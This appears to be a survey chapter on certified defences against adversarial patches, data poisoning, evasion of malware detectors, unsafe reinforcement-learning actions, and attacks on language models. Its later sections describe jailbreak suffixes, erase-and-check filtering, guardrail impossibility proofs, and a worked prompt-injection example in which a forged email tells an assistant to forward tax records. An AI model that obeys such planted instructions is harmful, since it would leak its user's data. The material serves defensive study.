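PatchCleanser hides a small part of the image and runs an ordinary classifier on the rest. The defender needs a set of masks that completely covers every possible patch with at least one mask. Masks of width m placed s pixels apart cover every patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, 36 masks are enough, with six positions in each direction, each mask 64 pixels wide and neighboring positions at most 33 pixels apart.

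The difficulty is that the defender does not know which mask hides the patch, and the attacker may control the prediction under all the others. Xiang and colleagues solve this with two rounds of masking:

1. Apply each mask on its own. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each prediction that differs from the most common one, keep its mask in place and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If all of these predictions agree with it, return its label.
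3. If no prediction passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

This procedure always gives the right label if the classifier is correct on the clean image under every pair of masks. When a mask hides the patch, the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly. The first round therefore cannot agree on a wrong label. In the second round, a wrong prediction always fails the test, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the most common label in the first round is wrong, the prediction under the mask that hides the patch differs from it and passes the test, because the image still matches a masked clean image whichever second mask is added.

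To certify a test image, the defender runs the classifier on all 666 combinations of one or two masks. On ImageNet, against a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%. The same network without a defence classifies 84.8% of clean images correctly, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The certificates require a classifier that works well with parts of the image missing, which ordinary training may not provide. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two normally trained traffic sign classifiers, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. It certified 1.7% of the test images for one and 4.8% for the other. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy with the defence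 by 0.6 and 2.4 points. When the researchers attacked the normally trained networks with real patches, accuracy was slightly lower with PatchCleanser than without it.

Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, extended the method to photographs with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

### Results on ImageNet

The table compares defences against a square patch that covers about 2% of an ImageNet picture. The figures are percentages from comparisons in *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Greedy Cutout trains classifiers to cope with masks, and PatchCURE is a faster method related to PatchCleanser. The smoothed vision transformer and VOT take votes on partial views, as column smoothing does.

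| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing (2020) | 44.4 | 14.0 |
| PatchGuard (2020) | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| Smoothed vision transformer (2021) | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| Greedy Cutout (2023) | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| VOT (2024) | 71.4 | 41.2 |
| PatchCURE (2024) | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3 | 39.5 |

CertMask reports higher accuracy than any of these, at 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified. It uses only one round of masking, with masks placed so that six of them hide any possible patch. If the predictions disagree and one class has exactly six votes, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common class.

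The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover every patch six times, but not that the vote then gives the right label. For this patch size, the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks, so the attacker may influence 1,170 of the predictions. If all 1,170 go to one wrong class, the right class has exactly six votes and wins. But if the attacker lets one go to the right class, that class has seven votes, and CertMask returns the wrong class because it has the most votes. The 75.5% is therefore not a proven lower bound on accuracy under attack. The best figure in the table supported by a sound argument is Greedy Cutout's 64.9%.

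All of these results assume a single patch of known maximum size. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify any 224×224-pixel image against two 48×48-pixel patches.

### Inputs that already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificates apply to clean test images, but a deployed system may receive an image that already contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues proved that masking defences of this kind can never certify such an image if the patch changes the classifier's answer. Certification requires the classifier to give the same label with and without masks, but the mask that hides the patch restores the original label. PatchCleanser still returns the right answer if the clean image had a certificate, but the system can't determine this from the image it receives.

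For small perturbations, a system can deal with this problem if the classifier is robust at twice the attacker's radius. For patches, the equivalent is to prove that the label would stay the same if a second patch were added. MRCert does this with up to four masks. If a received image gives conflicting predictions, MRCert looks for a first mask that gives a label which stays the same when any two more masks are added, and returns that label. It issues a certificate if the label also stays the same when any three more masks are added.

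A clean image that keeps its correct label under every combination of four masks will get a certificate whatever single patch the attacker adds. This holds for 15.6% of ImageNet images with a 32-pixel patch and 38.7% with a 16-pixel one. In a test on 500 images with 32-pixel patches, all of which fooled the undefended network, PatchCURE returned the right label for 62.2% of the images and MRCert for 49.0%. MRCert also certified the right label for 24.8% of the images, while PatchCURE certified none.

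### Votes from models with separate training data

The same count gives certificates against poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data. The defender divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. Adding or removing one training example affects only one model, so it reduces the lead by at most two votes. A lead of more than 2k votes is safe against k such changes.

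Partitioning only works as a defense if each example's partition doesn't depend on the other examples, a condition set out in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026). If the defender dealt out the examples in list order, an attacker could insert one at the top and shift all the rest into different partitions. Assigning each example by a hash, a number computed from its own content, avoids this.

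In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) used partitions to protect a language model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 partitions and fine-tuned a copy of the same small model on each. The median certificate was 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is about the maximum possible with 500 votes. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But running all 500 models on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, because all the copies started from the same pretrained model.

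Counting votes assumes that one poisoned example is always enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculated how many wrong labels each model could tolerate. In one CIFAR-10 test with strongly regularised models, which depend less on any single example, they certified predictions against a median of 219 changed labels with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. In several of their tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble. Their main calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it covers changes to labels but not to the training images.

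## Architectures that rule out a whole class of manipulation

Leaving out inputs and counting votes both limit how much of the data an attacker can reach. A designer can instead let the network read everything but restrict the functions it can compute, so that one kind of change never helps the attacker, whatever its size. Lipschitz limits and small receptive fields also restrict the function, but they protect only against small changes or changes to a small region. The guarantees in this section hold for all weights the architecture permits, so retraining cannot break them.

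### Scores that can only rise

Spammers have long got past filters by adding harmless words to their messages, and malware authors do the same with harmless code. They mostly add and rarely remove, because removing part of a program may stop it from working. A monotone detector makes such additions useless. Its score f satisfies

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′,

where x ≤ x′ means that no feature has a lower value in x′ than in x. If each feature records whether a program contains something, adding content can only turn zeros into ones, so the malware score cannot fall.

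Raising an input never lowers a network's output if none of the weights are negative and the activation functions never decrease. No sum in the first layer can fall when an input rises, a ReLU preserves this order, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The constant terms may be negative because they don't depend on the input. To keep the weights from being negative, the training program can set any negative weight to zero after each update.

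Suppose a detector reads three features, each 0 or 1: whether a program encrypts many files (e), deletes backups (d) and shows a licence agreement (c). It computes

h₁ = ReLU(2e + d − 2c),  h₂ = ReLU(e + d − 1),  score = h₁ + 2h₂,

and flags a program if the score is at least 4. Ransomware that encrypts files and deletes backups scores 3 + 2 = 5. If its author adds a licence agreement, h₁ falls to 1 and the score to 3, so the ransomware gets through, even though both weights in the last layer are positive. Replacing the −2 with 0 makes the network monotone, and the disguised ransomware scores 5 again.

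The author can still rewrite the ransomware so that it no longer deletes backups, which lowers the score to 2. The constraint can also cause false positives. A legitimate backup manager may encrypt files, delete old backups and show a licence agreement. The original network gave it a score of 3 and let it pass, but the monotone network gives it 5. No other choice of non-negative weights would help, because the backup manager has every feature of the undisguised ransomware plus one more, and no feature can lower the score.

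### What the first monotone detectors gave up

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues measured this cost for malware detectors and spam filters in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018). One malware detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and the other looks for particular six-byte sequences. The attacker knew each model completely but could only add content. The table gives accuracy without attacks and the share of malicious items that evaded detection under attack, both in per cent.

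| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1 | 89.4 | 95.4 | 0.6 |
| Six-byte sequences | 95.5 | 91.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 96.5 | 82.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 99.7 | 93.6 | 100 | 0 |

Seven added words were enough to get every spam message past the ordinary 2006 filter, and four were enough for the 2007 one.

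The 0.6% for MalConv should have been zero. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a special padding value, which the network had learned to treat as weak evidence of malware. Appending content to a file replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence. Other researchers later showed that the non-negative MalConv was vulnerable to appended content. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traces the problem to the first layer, which uses a table to convert each byte into a list of numbers. This step is not monotone even if all the numbers in the table are non-negative. The guarantee requires every stage to be monotone, including the one that turns a file into features.

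Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, therefore began by selecting and recoding the features. They kept all or part of 8 of 13 feature categories and dropped features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts. Attackers can easily remove a digital signature but would struggle to obtain one from Microsoft or Dell, so the recoded feature is 1 when the trusted signature is missing. Attackers can also switch between packers, tools that hide a program's contents, so one feature records whether the program uses any packer at all.

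With about 1% false alarms, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector with all the features. Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either of two detectors did. One such pair caught 73% with 1.1% false alarms. The monotone detector in that pair caught 56% on its own, and adding content to those programs could not hide them.

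Microsoft deployed monotone models alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the monotone models blocked malware that no other model caught. Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures because some attackers impersonate registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates. The ransomware LockerGoga, which appeared in early 2019, was signed with such a certificate. A forged business identity would not have produced a signature from the companies on Incer and colleagues' list, but the case shows that a monotone model's protection depends heavily on judging correctly what attackers can do.

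Monotone models can also monitor a program while it runs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new line in the program's activity log can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so harmless actions after a suspicious one cannot lower the estimate.

### A cheaper constraint in 2026

Making every weight non-negative restricts a network more than necessary. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, constrain only the last layer of their Android malware detector, MalSets. An ordinary text encoder turns the name of each feature, such as a requested permission, into a list of numbers. The same small network φ processes each list separately, and MalSets takes the largest value in each position j:

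r_j = max of φ_j(s) over all features s in the app.

Adding a feature does not change the other features' values, so no maximum can fall. The last layer adds up the r_j with non-negative weights. The network φ can have negative weights without breaking the guarantee. The text encoder also lets the detector use features that were absent from its training data, which matters because 85% of the distinct features in the test period did not occur in the training year.

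Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating each detector every month. The attacks added at most 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The table gives each detector's F1 score without attacks and its evasion rate under the strongest attack. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. DeepDrebin is an older neural network detector.

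| Detector | Layers with non-negative weights | F1 | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | None | 37.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | Last only | 17.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | All | 13.1 | 0% |
| MalSets without the constraint | None | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | Last only | 38.4 | 0% |

MalSets does slightly better than the unconstrained DeepDrebin, but the constraint still lowers its score by almost ten points. That loss looks smaller if attacks are common. When the monthly updates included attacked apps, the unconstrained version learned to detect many of them, but its F1 score fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 against attackers who went further to keep their apps from being selected for labelling. MalSets stayed at 38.4 in both cases.

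The guarantee covers added content and the removal of harmless features. Herzog and colleagues leave open how well an attacker could remove incriminating features without breaking the malware. Monotonicity does not prevent an attacker from poisoning the training data.

### Checking monotonicity after training

An engineer can also train an unrestricted network and then use a verifier to try to prove that it is monotone. Two of the 2026 competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe include such tests. One contains networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return. Widening the range of prices in a query, for example, should never lower the estimate. The other, from Collins Aerospace, contains three networks that use sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Its monotonicity tests cover shifts of 5% to 20% from a given set of readings.

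Such a proof applies to one set of weights and one region of inputs, so the engineer has to repeat it after retraining. A monotone architecture needs no proof for each network, but it may exclude useful functions. For example, the output of the small network used earlier to compare verifiers, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), never falls as x rises, although the network has a negative weight. No ReLU network with only non-negative weights can compute this function, because the slope of such a network never decreases as its input grows, and this function's slope drops from 1 to 0 at x = 0.5. A verifier could still prove that the small network is monotone. Architectures that combine minimums and maximums can represent such functions, but when Herzog and colleagues used one as the last stage of MalSets, the F1 score was 37.3, no better than with the plain layer.

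### Exact symmetry

For some changes, the score should not move in either direction. A satellite photograph has no natural top, so a classifier should give the same answer however someone turns it. Let g turn a square image by 90 degrees, and let f be any network. The averaged network

F(x) = [f(x) + f(gx) + f(g²x) + f(g³x)] / 4

gives the same output for all four orientations. If f gives them scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, F gives each one 0.6, because turning the image only changes the order of the four terms. Rounding can depend on that order, so a careful program sorts the scores before adding them.

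The same proof works for any finite group, meaning a finite set of transformations that includes the reverse of each one and the combination of any two, if the average is taken over the whole group. Averaging does not make the network robust to other changes, such as small alterations to pixels. But quarter turns preserve the distance between images, so a robustness certificate for one orientation of an image holds at the same radius for the other three. The network can no longer use orientation, which makes a handwritten 6 hard to tell from a 9.

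Averaging takes one run of the network for each transformation, which is impractical for large groups, such as the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders of a 20-item list. An invariant architecture gets the same guarantee in a single run. For example, MalSets processes each feature separately and takes the maximum, which does not depend on their order.

Most rotations of real images lack this exact structure. A quarter turn moves each pixel to the position of another, but a 10-degree turn requires software to blend neighbouring values. For example, shifting a row of four pixels, (0, 1, 0, 0), right by half a pixel and averaging neighbours gives (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Another half-pixel shift gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25), while a single one-pixel shift of the original row gives (0, 0, 1, 0). Two half shifts do not equal one full shift, so transforming the image does not just reorder the terms in the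 average. Averaging over many angles may still make a network more stable, but a guarantee needs a geometric verifier such as Super-DeepG.

Moving a real camera is even harder to handle because the view of the scene changes. One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues tests image classifiers against tiny simulated camera movements in scanned rooms, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

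### Letting only permitted actions through

A designer can also restrict a network's outputs. Suppose a network controls a patient's pump, which must never deliver more than 5 millilitres an hour. If the last layer replaces any output above 5 with 5 and any output below 0 with 0, no input can produce a forbidden rate. An attacker may still cause a harmful rate within the limits, such as 0 when the patient needs 3.

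Whether an action is safe usually depends on the situation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a separate program, called a shield, to an agent that learns by trial and error. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. It enforces a formal rule, for example that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds after it opens. It interferes only when the agent's choice could lead to a violation. The guarantee does not depend on what the agent has learned, so it also holds during training.

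The shield has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge. To find the safe actions, a program treats the problem as a game against the environment. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the environment can force the car into a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no new states. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the car in unmarked states.

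Suppose that at each step the car can change its speed by at most 1 and then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. If it chooses speed v and brakes from then on, it covers v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 cells before it stops. With 6 cells left and a current speed of 3, the shield permits speeds of 2 and 3 but blocks 4, because the car would need 10 cells to stop.

The shield keeps the car safe only if the brakes work as modeled. Suppose the road is icy and braking takes effect only every second step. The car chooses speed 3 with 3 cells left. Its first attempt to brake fails and it reaches the edge. On the next step it slows to 2 and goes over. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require a conservative model, which includes everything the real environment can do and possibly more, but can leave out details that don't affect safety. The shield also needs the correct distance and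 speed. If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, an attacker who fools that network can make the shield permit a dangerous speed.

Engineers seldom know the environment this well, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses sampled data to estimate a range for each relevant probability, then assumes the worst value in that range. The shield keeps a budget, which is the probability of breaking the rule that is still allowed. Suppose the budget is 5% and an action may lead to a state where the agent has at least a 30% chance of breaking the rule. If the range for reaching that state extends to 10%, the action uses 3% and the shield can permit it. If the range extends to 20%, the action could use 6%, so the agent may take it at most five times out of six and must otherwise choose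 an action that carries no risk.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that, for the estimated ranges, the shield permits every safe strategy and no unsafe one. The guarantee for the real environment holds only with high confidence, because the true probabilities may lie outside the ranges. More data narrows the ranges and gives the agent more freedom. The data must also describe the environment the agent will act in, so the guarantee would not cover an attacker who changes that environment afterwards.

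Simulations avoid this uncertainty because their rules are known. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training. In one test the agent must avoid lava on slippery ground. In another it must escape an adversary, and the shield assumes the adversary's worst possible behaviour.

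### Matching the architecture to the attacker

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) starts from the changes an attacker can make. A detector is robust if none of those changes can turn a program it flags into one it passes. If the attacker can add content but not remove it, adding content must never lower the score, which calls for a monotone network. If the attacker can also reverse each change, as with rotating an image or reordering a list, both versions must get the same verdict, which calls for symmetry. Similarly, a shield's model must match what the environment can do.

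A monotone network's protection against added content can fail if adding content lowers a feature. EMBER, a widely used feature set for Windows programs, includes the proportion of each byte value in a file's readable text. An attacker can lower that proportion by adding text made of other bytes, without removing anything. On these features, a monotone network resisted all eight attacks for only 71.5% of the malware tested, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

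Gimenez and colleagues also picked 40 features that an attacker without the source code can hardly reduce, such as the number of sections in a file. The monotone network then resisted every attack in the test, as the theory predicts, but so did an ordinary network. The monotone network had a 69.0% probability of scoring a random malicious program above a random harmless one, compared with 89.9% for the ordinary network. The monotone constraint therefore lowered this probability by about 21 points and gave a guarantee against untried attacks, but no measured gain against the tested ones.

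Combining features can sometimes restore the match. If an attacker can replace calls to one Windows function with calls to an equivalent one, the count for the first function falls and the count for the second rises, but their sum stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues' system ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of attacks. On the EMBER features, it resisted attacks for 96.0% of the malware, and its ranking score was 93.0%, slightly above the ordinary network's 91.6%. Its guarantee holds only if the examples include every kind of change the attacker can make.

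No useful architecture can rule out manipulation by small pixel changes. A long enough series of small changes turns any image into any other, so a network that kept the same label through every small change to every image would give all images the same label. A useful classifier must therefore have decision boundaries, and a certificate against small changes can cover only images far enough from them.

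## Language models that read untrusted text

An assistant built on a language model may read emails, web pages and shared documents written by strangers. The model receives this material and its user's instructions as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into this text, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the attack indirect when the instructions arrive in data the model reads, and direct when the user types them. In a jailbreak, a related attack, the user tries to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden.

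### Why the earlier certificates fit text poorly

Certificates for images assume that the input is a fixed-length list of numbers, each of which can change slightly. Text doesn't fit this assumption because a character can't change slightly, and inserting one shifts everything after it. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) therefore uses the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

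Edit distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning. Replacing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", while a faithful paraphrase may change almost every character. A classifier whose certificate covers even one edit must give both sentences about the drug the same label.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains a further problem with interval bounds. A network first converts each character into a list of numbers, called its embedding. If an attacker may replace any one character, the intervals at every position must cover the embeddings of the whole alphabet. Because intervals treat the positions as independent, the resulting box contains every text of that length, and the proof fails.

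The size of language models is also an obstacle, since they have billions of parameters and verifiers already struggle with tiny image transformers. Language models use attention, which is hard to bound, and those that write free text have no single label to certify.

### Certificates for one or two edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended the Lipschitz approach to edit distance. Their classifier reads characters, passes the embeddings through a convolution and adds up the results. One edit can change the gap between the scores of two classes by at most

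G = M(E) · M(K) · ‖w₁ − w₂‖.

M(E) is the most that one edit can change the embeddings. For an insertion or deletion, this is the largest norm of any embedding, and for a replacement, it is the largest distance between two embeddings. M(K) is the sum of the norms of the convolution's weight matrices, one for each position the edited character can occupy in the filter. The last factor is the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. During training, the network divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at or below 1. A margin of 2.4 then certifies the label against any two edits.

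The table gives accuracy in per cent. For one edit, the researchers found the exact robust accuracy by trying every possible edit. For two edits this took too long, so the table gives accuracy under an attack instead.

| Task | Clean | One edit, exact | One edit, certified | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
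| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |
| Fake news detection | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |

The fake news results come from only 50 articles, and the others from 1,000 texts each. On the news topics, computing a certificate took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 29 seconds for trying up to 85,686 edited versions of a text.

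The constraint lowers accuracy a lot. On held-out film review sentences, the constrained versions reached 63% to 67%, while the same architecture with ordinary training reached 86% to 89% but had no certificates. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score about 56%.

All of these networks have a single convolutional layer. Language models usually read tokens, which are words or parts of words, and changing one character can change how the software splits the text around it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues have no bound for the splitting step.

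### Checking shortened versions of a prompt

An attacker trying to get a harmful request past a safety filter can add far more than two characters. One well-known attack appends about 20 tokens of apparent gibberish. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 such suffixes, but *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to obtain a guarantee against all of them with 21 checks.

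The erase-and-check procedure runs a filter for harmful requests on the prompt as received, then on shortened versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to the last d. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the filter flags a harmful request P and an attacker appends at most d tokens to it, one of the shortened versions is exactly P, so the procedure rejects the altered prompt whatever the added tokens are.

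Erase-and-check doesn't need a robust filter. Kumar and colleagues trained a filter from DistilBERT, a small language model, and an attack that added 12 tokens got all 120 harmful test prompts past it. But the filter recognised all of those prompts in their original form, so its certified accuracy on them with erase-and-check was 100%. With the larger model Llama 2 as the filter, it was 92%. Voting on partly hidden images also relies on some copies being free of the attacker's content, but it requires the right label to win the vote. With erase-and-check, the filter only has to flag one copy, because the attacker gains only by making a harmful prompt look safe.

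Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless text on each check, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The measured rejection rates were much lower, probably because the shortened versions of a prompt resemble one another. Against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, which was trained on shortened harmless prompts.

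The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. For a 100-token prompt, covering a block of up to 20 tokens at any position takes 1,811 checks, while covering six tokens scattered anywhere takes about 1.3 billion. Even on the short prompts in the experiments, the DistilBERT version took 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens.

The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rephrases the request or adds more than d tokens. It also does not fit indirect prompt injection well, because the attacker may have written the whole email, leaving no clean original to recover.

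### What the NIST theorem proves

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and monitors that block forbidden requests or answers. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) sets out the proof, which adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

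Vassilev assumes that prompts can be any length, that the policy blocks infinitely many of them, and that the guardrails work like a proof checker, which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The theorem concerns statements of the form "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

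Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of the blocked prompts. A program could then search all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement. Most of this program is the same for every n, and writing n takes only about log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits when n is a million. For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program this short can print. This is a contradiction, so there are true statements that the checker can never confirm.

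These statements, however, are about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that some prompt evades every set of guardrails. Vassilev's other arguments for that conclusion are mainly that language is endlessly ambiguous and that attackers keep succeeding. The conclusion can't hold for every guardrail, since nothing gets past one that refuses all prompts. Vassilev also gives a version for prompts of limited length, but a complete list of the forbidden prompts would then be a perfect guardrail, though one far too long to compile.

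*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more precise limit for guards that inspect a model's outputs. If the model can produce any text, a guard can block all forbidden texts and pass all permitted ones only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run does not, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do. Any guard that blocks every harmful program must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

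Neither result implies a minimum error rate in ordinary use. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Amer and colleagues point out that it may still be possible to enforce rules about actions exactly. A program cannot always tell whether a text will lead to a payment to an unknown account, but it can check the account number against a list of known accounts just before paying.

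### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), controls actions this way and also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans them. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the parts work together.

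A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. It never receives the emails or web pages that the task involves. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an address.

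The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

The plan depends only on the user's request, so no change to an email, however large, can alter it. A classifier has the same guarantee against changes to a feature it doesn't read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which gives machine-checked proofs about such designs, concludes that an injection cannot add a tool call.

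### An email with hidden instructions

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send the quarterly report to the address in Bob's latest email. An attacker has forged that email and hidden instructions in it to forward Ana's tax records to an outside address. An agent with a single model might obey, because the model that reads the email also controls the tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model has already written the plan:

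1. Find Bob's latest email.
2. Have the quarantined model extract an address from it.
3. Open the quarterly report.
4. Send the report to that address.

No step mentions the tax records, so they stay where they are. The hidden instructions may still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and without tags, step 4 would send the report there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also warns that separating the models does not by itself protect the data that passes between them.

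The tags prevent this attack. The report's tag lists Ana, Bob and the finance team as permitted readers, and the policy allows an attachment to go only to them. The attacker's address is not on the list, so the interpreter blocks the email.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case in a formal language for describing agents. The system sent the correct message despite the injection, and the recipient's address kept its "untrusted" label because it came from the email's text. A theorem called noninterference supports the guarantee by showing, roughly, that changes to untrusted inputs cannot affect any result the system labels as trusted.

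Refusals can leak information too. In one design in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an agent with private notes never sends them, no matter how the quarantined model behaves. But an attacker who can see the refused requests and their arguments may still learn about the notes, because the quarantined model can copy parts of them into an argument. Showing only the name of the refused tool reveals nothing.

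### The loss of usefulness

The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents tasks such as handling email and making bank payments, with injections planted in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than simpler defences, such as limiting the available tools or marking which text is data.

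Some tasks conflict with the design because their steps depend on untrusted text. If Ana asks her assistant to do whatever is on the list her manager emailed, the privileged model can't write a full plan without reading the list. It could include a branch for every likely item, but the email would then determine which branch runs. An attacker who changed the email couldn't add a tool call to the plan, but could choose among those already there.

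The policy can also block legitimate requests. If Bob really has a new address, it won't be on the report's list of readers, so the system has to refuse or ask Ana for approval. If it asks too often, she may start approving requests without reading them.

CaMeL is also much slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which reran it on AgentDojo with the same model in both roles. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models should help with faulty plans, but not with tasks where the untrusted text has to determine what happens next.

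Several systems from 2026 extend the design. *CaMeLoT* checks plans before they run, using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* covers groups of agents, where an injection in one agent's database can reach another agent through their messages. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It limits how the agent can call the quarantined model and adds redundant checks, but it has no policies based on tags, so its protection against manipulated data is weaker.

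### False content and permitted harms

CaMeL doesn't check whether a text is true. If Ana asks for a summary of a product's reviews and the seller wrote them all, the plan runs as intended but the summary is wrong. An invoice with a false bank account number is more dangerous, because if the policy allows payments to accounts taken from invoices, the attacker gets paid without injecting any instructions. A stricter policy could require the account to match the supplier's record, but the policy's author has to anticipate the need for that rule.

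The tags also have to be correct. If the system tags a shared document as trusted when outsiders can edit it, an attacker can bypass the policy by editing the document. Because the privileged model treats the user's request as trusted, the separation does not protect against a user with harmful aims.

### Proving the enforcing code correct

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter and the policy code. A bug that drops a tag could let the report go to the attacker even though the design is sound. But this code is ordinary software, which is much easier to reason about than a language model, and language models can now write proofs that it is correct.

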